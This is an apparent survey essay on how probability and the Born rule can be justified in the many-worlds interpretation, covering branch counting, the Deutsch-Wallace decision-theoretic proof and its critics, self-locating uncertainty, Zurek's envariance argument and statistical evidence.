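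Khawaja supports it with an argument about accuracy. He scores a credence by its squared distance from the truth and adds up the scores of all the experimenter's successors. With two "down" branches and one "up" branch, a credence of 2/3 in "down" gives a total error of 2 × (1/3)² + (2/3)², or about 0.67. The Born rule's credence of 0.1 in "down" gives 2 × 0.9² + 0.1² = 1.63. A many-worlds theorist would object that the scores should be weighted before they are added. Khawaja replies that a successor in a low-weight branch is just as wrong, and that pain there hurts just as much. He argues that anyone who insists on weighting would have to accept agony for millions of low-weight successors in exchange for a modest benefit to a handful of high-weight ones.

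Wallace objects that there is no number of branches to count, but Khawaja answers that a vague number can still guide belief. If the share of "down" branches lies between two values, depending on how one makes "branch" precise, a person can spread their credence over the same range. Khawaja does not estimate how wide that range would be. The share could vary less than the total number of branches if a finer description multiplied every kind of branch equally, but there is no obvious reason why a planet full of people and a dead one would split at the same rate. The range for human survival might run from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

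Khawaja argues that people in a branching universe would have at least as much reason to count branches as to use the Born rule's weights. He isn't asking physicists to give up the Born rule. Experiments support the weights, so his argument is a problem for many-worlds. It therefore doesn't help someone who believes in many-worlds and wants to count surviving branches.

### Simulated branches

Both sides usually picture a tree that keeps splitting forever, with a separate branch for every sequence of outcomes. Strasberg and Schindler tested that picture by simulating an isolated quantum system on a computer. The system had one yes-or-no property and up to 25,000 dimensions. The number of dimensions is the largest number of states that a single measurement could perfectly tell apart. They solved the Schrödinger equation exactly and divided the state into histories, according to whether the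 property was 0 or 1 at each of up to 250 moments. For 250 moments there are 2²⁵⁰ histories, too many to follow, so they grouped them by their number of 1s and calculated how strongly each group interfered with the others.

When the two values had equal weight, the typical history contained 125 ones. Groups close to that number stayed separate. Interference began to grow about eight ones (one standard deviation) away in either direction and rose almost to its maximum further out. When the weights were 0.2 and 0.8, the separate groups clustered around 200 ones. A simple count of sequences would peak at 125 in both cases. Most of the sequences that make a simple count disagree with the Born rule were therefore not separate branches.

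This looks like the kind of further structure that Kent demanded, and it comes from the Schrödinger equation alone. But the pattern lost any clear physical meaning when the two researchers made the coupling inside the system very strong. They were sceptical that the result could explain the Born rule in general, but said they did not know.

A larger study by Strasberg, Schindler and colleagues (2026), *Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records in Isolated Quantum Systems*, used up to 60,000 dimensions and 200 moments, and again found that histories with unusual statistics began to interfere. It also found a new difficulty with counting branches. A system can have only as many perfectly distinct histories as it has dimensions, but it can have vastly more that are almost distinct. Any two of these may be easy to tell apart even though the whole collection is not, because small errors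 add up. In the study's calculation, the errors become serious once the number of histories reaches a threshold, which can be a tiny fraction of the number of dimensions. At that threshold, even the best possible record of the past identifies the right history at most about 85% of the time. The number of histories that barely interfere can therefore be much larger than the number that leave reliable records, so anyone counting branches would have to choose which of the two to count.

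Both studies used random numbers for the forces inside the system, and neither simulated anything like a laboratory. The unusual histories began to interfere when the possible histories far outnumbered the dimensions. Even 300 particles with two states each have 2³⁰⁰ dimensions, and the number of histories would reach that only after 300 two-way splits. Nobody knows whether the effect matters for the branches people care about.

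Other theorists have built countable worlds into the physics from the start. Hackebill and Poirier (2026), in *On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology*, examine theories in which a definite collection of worlds push on one another and together imitate a quantum wave. In these theories, the probability of an outcome is the share of worlds in which it occurs. When the wave splits, the existing worlds divide among the branches rather than multiplying, so a billion worlds that halve at every split would be down to about one per branch after 30 splits. Once the worlds are too far apart to affect one another, the predictions depart from those of quantum mechanics. Hackebill and Poirier conclude that a successful theory of this type probably needs a continuum of worlds, which can be measured, like the length of a line, but not counted one by one.

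### What a "fraction of branches" can mean

For someone who accepts many-worlds, a "fraction of branches" has to be a fraction of the weight, measured from a stated branch point, which is the moment the speaker treats as the start of the branching. "Most branches survive" means that the surviving branches hold more than half of that weight. Describing the branches in finer detail or making more spin measurements would not change this fraction.

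The fraction of branches in which humanity survives depends on the branch point. Suppose that, starting from today, humanity survives to 2100 in branches with a total weight of 0.1. Suppose also that countries sign a treaty on AI in branches with a total weight of 0.25, and that branches with both the treaty and survival have a total weight of 0.08. Someone who has just seen the treaty signed, and takes the signing as her branch point, should say that humanity survives in 0.08 / 0.25 = 32% of branches. This is consistent with someone saying 10% today, because the two figures use different branch points.

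Measuring from a very early branch point would make the figure useless for discussing AI. Strasberg and colleagues mention a possible branch in which the asteroid missed the Earth and dinosaurs still rule. If we measured from before the impact, that branch would count as one without living humans, even though no AI had harmed anyone in it.

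## Can decision theory explain why branch weight acts as probability?

The total weight of a set of branches stays the same however finely someone describes them, but that alone is no reason to treat weight as probability. A many-worlds theorist has to solve what Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, calls the Incoherence Problem and the Quantitative Problem. The first is how there can be any probability at all if every outcome of a measurement happens, since there then seems to be nothing to be uncertain about. The second is why the probabilities should follow the Born rule and not some other formula.

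Deutsch and Wallace tried to solve both problems by asking how a person should act. A buyer who accepts many-worlds still has to decide how much the $100 ticket on the electron coming out "down", which has weight 0.1, is worth to her. All of her future selves will be poorer by its price, but only some will collect. The price she is willing to pay shows how much the "down" branches count in her decisions. If rationality required her to value the ticket at $10, weight would guide her choices exactly as probability guides other people's, which on this approach is what it means for weight to be probability.

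### Deutsch's argument

In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, Deutsch (1999) imagined a player who knows a system's quantum state and will receive a payoff that depends on the result of a measurement. The value of the game is the guaranteed payoff she would find exactly as good as playing. He measured payoffs in utility, meaning how much they are worth to her, because a second million dollars usually matters less than the first.

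Deutsch made four assumptions about how a player values games, and none about probability. He assumed that her preferences are transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C) and that payoffs add up, so that receiving 3 and then 4 is as good as receiving 7. He also assumed that replacing part of a game with something of equal value leaves the value of the whole unchanged. Finally, he assumed that if playing a game is worth V, then acting as the bank, which pays out whatever the player wins, is worth −V.

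A game that pays 10 on "up" and nothing on "down", with equal amplitudes, has some value V. If the bank takes 10 off both payoffs, the game pays nothing on "up" and −10 on "down", and is worth V − 10. The bank's side of the original game pays −10 on "up" and nothing on "down", and is worth −V. These two games offer the same two payoffs with equal amplitudes and differ only in which result goes with which payoff. Deutsch treated them as the same game, so V − 10 = −V, and V = 5. If the amplitudes were unequal, the loss of 10 would have a different amplitude in each game, and the argument would fail.

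The result extends to any number of equal amplitudes. For four, the player starts with a two-way game and swaps each prize for another two-way game of the same value. Three needs a different argument. Let v be the unknown value of a game with three equal amplitudes and payoffs of 12, 3 and 0. If a fourth result is added with the same amplitude and a payoff of v, the enlarged game is also worth v, because the original three results are together worth v and so is the new one. But a game with four equal amplitudes is worth the average of its payoffs, so v = (12 + 3 + 0 + v)/4. This gives v = 5, the average of 12, 3 and 0.

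Now suppose a game pays 9 on "up", which has weight 2/3, and nothing on "down", which has weight 1/3. Deutsch splits the larger amplitude by bringing in a second system with three distinguishable states, a, b and c. If the result is "up", a device puts this system into an equal superposition of a and b. If the result is "down", the device puts it into c. The joint state is

√(1/3) |up⟩|a⟩ + √(1/3) |up⟩|b⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩|c⟩

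because √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3). All three amplitudes are now equal. The bank measures the second system, pays an extra 1 for a, takes back 1 for b and does nothing for c. This side game is worth nothing to the player whether she saw "up" or "down", so it doesn't change the value of the original. But the combined game has three equal amplitudes and payoffs of 10, 8 and 0, so it is worth 18/3 = 6. That is 2/3 × 9, which is what someone would pay if she thought "up" had a probability of 2/3.

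The same method works whenever the weights are fractions. For other weights, Deutsch bounded the value of the game between the values of slightly better and slightly worse games whose weights are fractions. He described the result as deriving a "tends to" from a "does". His player bets as if the outcomes were random, although she would say nothing random is happening.

Within months, Barnum, Caves and colleagues objected in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (1999) that Deutsch's derivation relies on hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace thought such critics were mistaken but agreed that Deutsch had left a premise unstated, namely that the player does not care which physical process carries out a measurement. Deutsch needed this premise to treat two games with swapped payoffs as the same game. Wallace set out to prove it from more basic premises.

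### Wallace's axioms

Wallace's agent believes in many-worlds and knows the weights of the possible results. His four axioms of richness concern what she can do, and his six axioms of rationality concern what she may prefer.

| Type | Axiom | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Richness | Reward availability | She can always arrange for all her future selves to receive a given prize. |
| Richness | Branching availability | She can split her branch into any number of branches, with any weights she likes. |
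| Richness | Erasure | She can wipe out every trace of how she won a prize, so that different ways of winning it end in the same physical state. |
| Richness | Problem continuity | If she can perform an act, she can perform any act that is similar enough to it. |
| Rationality | Ordering | She can rank all the acts open to her, with ties allowed, and her ranking is transitive. |
| Rationality | Diachronic consistency | If each of her future selves will prefer one way of continuing to another, she prefers it now. |
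| Rationality | Microstate indifference | She doesn't care about microscopic details that make no large-scale difference. |
| Rationality | Branching indifference | She doesn't care whether a branch splits, as long as nobody's prize changes. |
| Rationality | State supervenience | Her preferences depend only on the physical states that her acts produce, and not on how someone describes the acts. |
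| Rationality | Solution continuity | If she prefers one act to another, a small enough change to either one does not alter her preference. |

The theorem is that anyone who satisfies these axioms prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility, with branch weights as the probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice imply only that a rational person acts on some set of probabilities. Someone can satisfy them all and still be 99% sure that a fair coin will land heads. To rule that out, most philosophers add a separate principle that people should match their credences to the chances they know about. Wallace claims to prove the corresponding principle for branch weights.

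### How the proof works

Suppose act A gives the agent a prize on "up", act B gives the same prize on "down", and the amplitudes are equal. After either act, her future selves could erase all record of which result occurred. Erasing might cause extra branching, but by branching indifference they don't care. By diachronic consistency, the agent before the measurement therefore rates A exactly as good as A followed by erasing, and likewise for B. After erasing, A and B leave the same physical state, with half the weight on the prize and half on no prize. By state supervenience she must be indifferent between these two outcomes, and so, by transitivity, between A and B.

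The case of 2/3 and 1/3 uses the same two axioms. Act C measures a system with weights 2/3 and 1/3 and gives a prize on the heavier result. Act D measures a system with three equally weighted results and gives the same prize on two of them. After C, the winners could make another measurement that splits their branch into two branches of weight 1/3. Branching indifference implies that they don't mind the split, and diachronic consistency then implies that the agent doesn't mind it beforehand. With the extra split, C also has three branches of weight 1/3, two of which contain the prize. The erasing argument then shows that C is as good as D. In general, any two acts that give each prize the same total weight are equally good. Someone who counted branches would value C more with the extra split, so she must violate one of the two axioms.

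Wallace next proves that the agent can ignore a branch only if its weight is zero. If she could ignore a branch of weight 0.001, she could ignore each of 1,000 such branches that together make up her whole future, and she would care about nothing. Using this result and diachronic consistency again, he shows that moving weight from a worse prize to a better one always improves an act.

The last step gives each prize a utility. Say a car has utility 1 and no prize has utility 0. If the agent finds a holiday as good as a gamble that yields the car in branches of total weight 0.4 and nothing in the rest, the holiday has utility 0.4. Now take an act that yields the car with weight 0.2, the holiday with weight 0.5 and nothing with weight 0.3. The selves who win the holiday would be equally happy to trade it for that gamble, so by diachronic consistency the agent is indifferent to whether they trade.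 If they do, the car has a total weight of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, which is also the expected utility of the original act. The continuity axioms matter less. They exclude prizes that are infinitely better or worse than others, and they extend the result to acts with infinitely many possible prizes.

Mandolesi's *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) examines the proof's mathematics, identifies some problems and suggests corrections. Most of the dispute over the proof is about its axioms.

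Wallace thinks the core of the argument is symmetry, as in the old idea that each face of a die is equally likely because nothing distinguishes them. For a real die, exactly how it is thrown breaks the symmetry and determines which face comes up, so a theorist has to assume probabilities for the different ways of throwing it. In many-worlds, all the results occur, so nothing has to break the symmetry. He concludes that the proof works only if there are many worlds.

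### May an agent care about branches in other ways?

In *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Wilson distinguishes two groups of critics. The first group thinks that a branching universe contains nothing like the uncertainty that decision theory requires. The second accepts that the argument can begin but rejects its premises. The philosopher Huw Price belongs mainly to the first group. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), he argues that many-worlds gives people something new to care about, namely how things go across all the branches together. The agent isn't uncertain about this, because she knows that all the branches will exist, so her problem is more like dividing an estate among her children than betting on a horse.

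Price illustrates the difference with a story about a man who loses his right leg to a shark. A hospital offers to grow him a new one by copying his left leg, and he accepts the small risk that the operation will go wrong. Then he learns that the surgeons will actually copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. Price says he would be much less happy to go ahead, even if he were told that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight. In a single world, a patient can mostly ignore the version of himself who ends up legless, because that person will probably never exist. In many-worlds the legless man certainly exists, so the patient can't ignore him for the same reason, however low the branch's weight.

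Wallace replies that an agent moved by such cases can assign very low utilities to terrible outcomes. She will then turn down most gambles that help many of her future selves by hurting a few, while still following the theorem. If she refuses to accept any suffering, however low its weight, she violates solution continuity. Wallace points out that infinitely bad outcomes cause the same trouble in ordinary decision theory.

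This answers a person who is afraid of bad outcomes, but not one who cares about fairness. Price also imagines choosing between leaving $1,000 to each of seven children, and leaving $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many people would prefer the equal division, although it makes nobody better off. Suppose an agent has this preference about seven branches of equal weight. Six of her future selves want the extra $100 and the seventh loses nothing, so diachronic consistency requires her to prefer the unequal division. No choice of utilities for the individual prizes can represent her preference for the equal one. Wallace would have to call her irrational, and it is hard to see why she is, unless diachronic consistency is as compulsory as he believes.

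The philosopher David Albert invented a rule, not meant as serious advice, to show that other ways of caring about branches are possible. His agent cares about each branch in proportion to its weight multiplied by her body mass there, on the grounds that there is more of her in the branches where she is fatter. Wallace replies that this rule, too, violates diachronic consistency. The agent has no objection to dieting as such, but before a bet she wants her future selves who win to gain mass and those who lose to slim down. Her future selves don't share that wish, so she would have a reason to hire minders to enforce diets on them. This is a good answer to Albert's rule, because few people would want to live that way, but it again depends entirely on diachronic consistency.

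The philosopher David Papineau offered a more modest defense of many-worlds. Nobody has a generally accepted explanation of why people should act on objective chances in one-world physics either, so he suggested that many-worlds theorists may just assume that people should act on weights. Price rejects the comparison. He thinks that probability in a single world is, from the start, a guide for people who don't know which outcome will be real, so it needs no further justification. When all the outcomes are real, a theorist needs another reason to discount those with low weight. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003), Greaves accepts that there is no uncertainty and treats the weights as degrees of care, but that still leaves Price's question of why anyone should care in those proportions.

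### Do the axioms bind a rational person?

Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, lists coherent ways of life that break Wallace's axioms. One person ranks acts by how well her worst-off future self does, another by her best-off self, and a third by her median self, who does better than half of the others by weight.

The median rule does lead to odd behavior. In an example adapted from Kent, someone offers to pay this third person for every second she stands in a radiation field. Each second, she dies in branches with 0.1% of the remaining weight. If she decides one second at a time, she always accepts, because her median self survives and gets paid. But she would refuse an offer to stay for a full hour, because the branches in which she survives that long have a total weight of only about 3% (0.999³⁶⁰⁰). Kent concedes that such cases give some support to diachronic consistency, but he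 still thinks the rule is practical and defensible for ordinary, separate decisions.

Wallace considers diachronic consistency a condition of being an agent at all. He says that violations, as when someone asks a friend not to let her order a third glass of wine, are exceptions that make sense only because a person's plans usually hold together over time. In many-worlds, people branch constantly, so an agent in conflict with her future selves at every branching could not carry out any plan. Kent answers that people's values change in ways they can't predict, so the axiom holds only roughly and in the short term. He adds that he can consistently want some of his future selves to be kings and others beggars, for the sake of variety, while knowing that each beggar would rather be a king.

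Wallace defends branching indifference by arguing that nobody could live by any other rule, because branching happens constantly and there is no definite number of branches. In his 2005 paper, he added that someone who cared about branching could never assess the results of a decision, because she would have to work out how much branching the decision would cause over the lifetime of the universe.

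Kent argues that a rule isn't rational just because it is the only one available. He imagines people in a simulated multiverse who would like to value all their successors equally but cannot find out how many there will be. They know that the programmers write a small number in each successor's sky, and that the numbers for each outcome add up to a fixed total. Following the numbers is the only consistent rule they can apply, but the numbers don't matter, so the people have no reason to follow them. Branch weights are different because they belong to the structure of the quantum state and determine which components interfere. But Kent is right that the lack of an alternative doesn't by itself justify using the weights.

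Kent also proposes a rule that uses an agent's memories to avoid counting microscopic branches. If an experiment has three results, each successor gets a third of her concern. If one of these successors then sees a second experiment with two results, that third divides into two sixths. This rule escapes the usual contradiction in branch counting because a later split doesn't increase a successor's total share. Wallace can still exclude it with state supervenience. In the example above, the rule gives the prize a share of 1/2 in act C, where the first measurement has two results, and 2/3 in act D, where it has three. But the two acts leave the same physical state after the winners in C have split and everyone has erased their memories, so Kent's agent must care about how she got there. Wallace thinks this is as impractical as caring about the number of branches, since there is no exact fact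 about how a history divides into separate splits. That objection seems less convincing against a rule based on what people remember than against branch counting.

Acting on weights can be impractical too. Suppose an act has small, ordinary effects nearly everywhere but also creates a branch of weight 10⁻²⁵ with a utility of −10³⁰. That branch lowers the expected utility by 100,000, so the agent has to find and assess it before she can decide. Kent notes that people have no agreed limit on how bad the destruction of the Earth would be, so they can't exclude such cases in advance. He also objects that branches have no exact boundaries, and so no exact weights, which means nobody could have the complete ranking that the ordering axiom requires. This objection worries me less than his others.

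 The ambiguity in the weights is probably tiny, so it should matter only when two acts are almost equally good.

In the second part of his *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018), Mandolesi also concludes that the proof does not show that it would be rational to decide by the Born rule. The theorem rules out many alternatives to the Born rule for people who accept its axioms, as most people would in everyday decisions. But Price's fair-minded agent and Kent's lover of variety know what they want and can act on it, and calling them irrational seems to assume much of what Wallace hoped to prove. In 2026, Blackshaw and Franklin still described probability in many-worlds as "strongly contested".

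### Is the argument circular?

Wallace's argument assumes an agent in a world that already has branches. He relies on decoherence to produce them, but decoherence never completely removes the interference between components. In 2007 the philosopher David Baker objected that physicists can justify ignoring a component with a tiny squared amplitude only if it is improbable, and that calling it improbable for that reason assumes the Born rule. If Baker is right, Wallace's derivation of the rule is circular, because the branches it starts from depend on the rule. Kent credits the physicist Wojciech Zurek with a similar worry, that Wallace shows at most that the Born rule follows if it is first assumed.

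Many-worlds theorists reply that "small" has a meaning here that doesn't involve probability. Squared amplitude measures how far apart two quantum states are, and that distance stays the same as both states evolve under the Schrödinger equation. If a state starts very close to one in which two components evolve separately, it stays close. Theorists can therefore say that the components behave almost independently without mentioning chances or bets.

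This reply adequately explains why there are branches with people in them. It is weaker on the tiny leftover parts of the state, which may not behave like an ordinary world at all. To dismiss those parts as unimportant, and not just small, a theorist needs a reason to care less about low weight. The theorem can't provide that reason until the theorist has established that there is an agent with branches.

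### Is the theorem redundant?

In 2014 the philosophers Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault argued that the theorem either conflicts with ordinary scientific reasoning or is unnecessary. Suppose physicists repeatedly measure electrons for which "up" has weight 0.9. In a few branches of very low weight, they see "up" only half the time. By ordinary reasoning they should then bet at even odds, but the theorem requires them to keep betting at nine to one. In the other branches they see "up" about 90% of the time, so they can set their odds from their records and don't need the theorem.

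March, in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, answers that there is no conflict if the theorem concerns conditional credence. The theorem then requires a credence of 0.9 in "up" on the assumption that many-worlds is true and the electrons are in that state. Physicists who see "up" half the time can abandon that assumption. They would have to ignore their results only if they had been completely certain of it beforehand, and the same is true of complete certainty in any theory.

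They would be wrong to give up the theory, since it is true in this example. Wallace accepts that some people will be misled, and compares them with people under surveillance. Suppose that everyone being watched can tell, and that the government says it watches one person in ten million, chosen at random. Each person being watched has good reason to think the government is lying and watches far more people, even if it is telling the truth.

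March answers the charge of redundancy by arguing that the theorem makes the Born rule a prediction of many-worlds. Without the theorem, many-worlds implies only that every sequence of results occurs somewhere, which is true whether a physicist sees 90 ups in 100 or 50. She may learn from her records how to bet, but they can't count for or against many-worlds until the theory predicts what she should expect. Given such a prediction, an account of evidence like Hilary Greaves and Wayne Myrvold's can explain how experiments support the theory.

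March is right that the theorem serves a purpose, but it may not be enough to achieve it. Kent imagines a simulated world that splits in two whenever someone presses a button, with a 0 appearing in one copy and a 1 in the other. The programmers secretly make every feeling in the 0 copy three times as intense. Anyone who knew this would have a reason to care three times as much about what happens there, as if the copies had weights of 3/4 and 1/4. But after many presses, most copies contain about as many 0s as 1s, so these weights are a poor guide to what most inhabitants see. The example doesn't carry over directly to quantum branches, because they have no definite number and we therefore can't say what happens in most of them. But it does show that a reason to care about branches in proportion to their weight need not be a reason to expect results in that proportion. Experiments can support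 many-worlds only if people have a reason to expect the results they see.

### What follows if the theorem holds?

If the axioms are correct, a person who believes in many-worlds should use branch weights wherever she would otherwise use probabilities. If she knows that humanity survives in branches with a total weight of 0.1, she should plan as she would for a 10% chance of survival. The theorem is equally compatible with a weight of 0.9, because it covers only how she should use the weights, not what happens in each branch.

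Wallace assumes that his agent knows the weights. A physicist can know them for an electron because she prepared its state, but nobody prepared a state for human history. Someone who is unsure of the weights also has to use her own credences about them. For example, if she is 50% confident that survival has weight 0.9 and 50% confident that it has weight 0.1, she should act as if the chance of survival were 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though she is certain that the weight is not 0.5. To find out which weight is right, she would have to study AI, the people building it and the effects of quantum events on both.

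## What other grounds are there for the Born rule, and do any hold?

Wallace's theorem concerns how a person should act, but experiments can support a theory only if people know what to expect when it is true. Some theorists have therefore looked for a reason to expect results in proportion to their weights. They start from a kind of ignorance that remains in many-worlds even for someone who knows the whole quantum state.

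### Not knowing which branch you are in

The physicist Lev Vaidman drew attention to this ignorance in 1998 with a story about a sleeping experimenter, retold in Baxter's *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026). While she sleeps, a machine measures an electron and moves her to one room if the result is "up" and to another if it is "down". The rooms look identical inside. On the many-worlds interpretation, a woman wakes in each room. Neither can tell which room she is in, even if she knows the quantum state of the universe perfectly. Philosophers call this uncertainty about one's own place in the world self-locating uncertainty.

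Sebens and Carroll (2014) point out in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* that an ordinary detector decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a brain needs tens of milliseconds to process a thought. Every observer, even one who stays awake, therefore spends a moment in a branch whose result she does not yet know. The moment is too short for her to form an opinion, but she can work out later what her credences should have been.

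In 2019, Vaidman and McQueen postulated that a branch's squared amplitude gives the probability of being in it, and compared this with the postulate that collapse theories need. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, also counts their paper among the derivations of the Born rule from physical symmetries. Sebens and Carroll wanted a derivation that relied on a general rule for self-locating credences.

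### Should events elsewhere affect her credence?

They began with a principle from the philosopher Adam Elga, who imagined Dr. Evil living in a base on the moon. Dr. Evil learns that philosophers on Earth have built exact copies of the base and of him inside it. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should give equal credence to being the original and being the copy. The same reasoning seems to support branch counting, since observers in different branches can also be in indistinguishable situations.

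But branch counting, as in the machine example, lets a second measurement change an experimenter's credence about the first, even if the second is in another laboratory and she has not looked at either result. Sebens and Carroll object that nothing has happened to her or her detector. Their principle is that her credence about a result should depend only on the state of herself and the detector. They don't share Wallace's objection that the change is inconsistent over time, because they think self-locating credences can reasonably change without new evidence, as Dr. Evil's would if someone built more copies of him.

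For equal amplitudes, they derive the Born rule by adding a second screen. The first screen shows "up" or "down". The second shows a heart for "up" and a diamond for "down". They then compare this setup with one where the second screen is wired the other way round, so that it shows a heart for "down" and a diamond for "up".

The experimenter hasn't looked at either screen. The wiring of the second screen makes no difference to her and the first screen, so her credence in "down" must be the same in both laboratories. Considered without the first screen, she and the second screen are also in the same state in both laboratories, because the heart and the diamond have equal weights either way. Her credence in a heart must therefore be the same too. But a heart means "up" in the first laboratory and "down" in the second. Putting these together,

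P₁(up) = P₁(heart) = P₂(heart) = P₂(down) = P₁(down)

where P₁ and P₂ are her credences in the first and second laboratories. The two results must each have a credence of 1/2. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, rewiring the screen would change the heart's weight from 0.9 to 0.1, so the second equality would fail. For weights of 2/3 and 1/3, Sebens and Carroll use extra screens to divide "up" into two parts, each with the same weight as "down", and show that all three parts are equally probable.

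The weak point is which changes count as irrelevant. In the general form of their principle, Sebens and Carroll exclude changes that create new copies of the observer elsewhere, since nobody thinks Dr. Evil should ignore those. But they also hold that the whole world branches whenever any part of it does, so a measurement in another laboratory creates new copies of the experimenter. They reply that this causes no contradiction in the quantum case, but concede that the extra copies could turn out to matter. Someone who counts branches thinks they matter, and the principle gives her no independent reason to change her mind.

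There may also be only one experimenter just after the detector branches. The same quantum state can describe one woman beside a branched detector or two identical women beside two detectors. Sebens and Carroll choose the second description, which they need because a single woman would have nothing to be uncertain about. Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, thought the problems he found probably doomed their proposal.

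Even if they are right, the uncertainty comes after the measurement, and people have to decide before it. Sebens and Carroll consider a bet that costs $20 and pays $50 on "down", which has weight 1/2. Before seeing the result, all the experimenter's successors will value the bet at $5 more than it cost, so she should take it for their sake. This argument assumes that she ought to follow their wishes, and that each of them cares only about her own branch.

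Their approach does not always give the Born rule, either. Suppose a woman is asleep during a measurement whose two results, "up" and "down", have equal weights. If the result is "up", she wakes on Monday, forgets waking, and wakes again on Tuesday. If it is "down", she wakes only on Monday. When she wakes, a stronger version of the principle requires her to give equal credence to the three possible awakenings, so her credence in "up" is 2/3, not the 1/2 that the Born rule gives. In general, each observer she might be gets a share of her credence in proportion to the weight of that observer's branch, so a branch with more such observers gets more shares.

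### Zurek's symmetry

Wojciech Zurek used a similar argument but had no need of a sleepy or slow-witted observer. Zurek (2005), in *Probabilities from Entanglement, Born's Rule from Envariance*, starts with an electron entangled with something in its environment, here the pointer from the earlier example, with equal amplitudes:

√½ |up⟩|left⟩ + √½ |down⟩|right⟩

Someone acts on the electron alone and swaps "up" with "down". This changes the joint state, because "down" now goes with "left". Someone else can restore it by acting on the pointer alone and swapping "left" with "right". Zurek assumes that acting on the pointer can't change the electron's state. Since the joint state is back where it started, the electron's state must be too, so the first swap can't have changed it. If probabilities depend only on the electron's state, the two results must therefore be equally probable. With unequal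 amplitudes, the second swap would not restore the original state, so Zurek handles those cases by dividing the larger components into equal parts, much as Deutsch did.

Zurek contrasts this with a card player who doesn't care when someone swaps two face-down cards, because she doesn't know which is which. That swap still moves the cards. For the entangled electron, the swap changes nothing that any measurement on the electron could detect. Zurek therefore thinks these probabilities describe an objective symmetry and not merely someone's ignorance.

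Sebens and Carroll find Zurek's argument for the formula persuasive, but say he never makes clear what the probabilities are probabilities of. He says an observer can be ignorant of the outcome of a measurement she is about to make. That would be a good answer if only one outcome were going to happen, but in many-worlds every possible outcome happens.

Zurek's version has the advantage of avoiding the reduced density matrix, the standard way to represent one part of an entangled system. He avoids it because physicists usually justify it with the Born rule, the very rule he is trying to derive. Physicists also use this tool to study decoherence, and *Decoherence, the measurement problem, and interpretations of quantum mechanics* concludes that deriving the rule from decoherence alone would therefore be circular. Sebens and Carroll use a reduced density matrix to describe the experimenter and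 her detector. They defend this choice but list a fuller justification as work still to do.

### Why the square and not the cube?

A theorem from March 2026 assumes less about probability. In *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight*, Lela (2026) asks which weights can consistently be given to stable records, such as the position of a pointer. A weight is "refinement-stable" if, whenever a record divides into two mutually exclusive records, their weights add up to the weight of the original.

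Each record corresponds to a component of the quantum state, and each component has a length. When a record divides, its component becomes two perpendicular components, so their lengths obey Pythagoras's theorem. For example, a component of length 5 could divide into components of lengths 3 and 4. If weight were length, the total weight after the division would be 7 instead of 5. If weight were length cubed, the total would be 27 + 64 = 91 instead of 125. If weight is length squared, the total stays at 25, because 9 + 16 = 25.

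To show that nothing else works, Lela needs two conditions. The first is that two records with the same possible divisions have the same weight. The second is that there are enough possible divisions. For any two lengths whose squares add up correctly, some real division of the record must produce them. (If weight varies smoothly with length, it is enough for real divisions to come as close as anyone likes.) Together, these conditions imply that weight depends only on length, and that the weight g satisfies

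g(√(r₁² + r₂²)) = g(r₁) + g(r₂)

for all lengths r₁ and r₂. The only solutions that are never negative are multiples of the square.

The conditions exclude branch counting, which can give different weights to components of the same length, so someone who counts branches can reject the first condition. Even someone who accepts both conditions has no reason to think that a record's weight is the probability of seeing it, because the theorem would still hold if weight measured something nobody had reason to care about.

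### Caring without uncertainty

Greaves, who treats branch weights as degrees of care, holds that an experimenter who knows the quantum state has nothing to be uncertain about before a measurement. She argues that whatever reasons an ordinary person has to care about her one future are also reasons for the experimenter to care about all of her futures.

This removes the puzzle about probability but creates a problem for Deutsch's argument, which assumes that the experimenter doesn't care which physical process carries out a measurement. Greaves thinks that assumption is plausible for someone who is uncertain about a single result, but hard to justify for someone who is dividing her concern among many successors, because different processes may produce different branches. She therefore accepts, more or less as a basic principle, that a rational person acts as if the Born rule were true. Deutsch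 and Wallace's work shows that the principle is coherent, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects it.

### How can evidence count if everything happens?

The evidence for quantum mechanics is largely statistical. Physicists calculate the probability of each outcome, then repeat the experiment many times to see whether the frequencies match. Greaves and Myrvold (2008), in *Everett and evidence*, insist that many-worlds must be able to make sense of this reasoning. Otherwise, a physicist who adopts many-worlds because she trusts quantum mechanics loses her reason for that trust.

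Mistakes in weighing the evidence can favor many-worlds as well as count against it. Suppose a rival theory says that there is one world and that each of two results has a chance of 1/2. Under the rival theory, the exact sequence a physicist sees in ten measurements has a probability of 1/1,024. Many-worlds implies that someone was certain to see that sequence. If she treated that certainty as the probability of her evidence, the odds in favor of many-worlds would rise by a factor of 1,024 whatever she had seen, so the measurements wouldn't test the theory.

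She needs a probability for the sequence she herself sees. If she can use the sequence's weight as that probability, ordinary methods work again. Sebens and Carroll give the example of a physicist who thinks it equally likely that an electron's "up" component has weight 0.9 or 0.1. If she sees "up", her credence that the weight is 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A second "up" from an electron prepared in the same way would raise it to about 0.99.

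Greaves and Myrvold tried to justify this without assuming whether there is one world or many. Jansson outlines their argument in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*. They consider a rational person who bets on experiments whose several possible results may all be real. Her choices fit some set of numbers that work like probabilities. Under further conditions, she also acts as if there were a best set of numbers, which she can learn about from experience unless she is too dogmatic. These numbers are chances in a one-world theory and branch weights in many-worlds, which takes as a basic assumption that the weights equal squared amplitudes.

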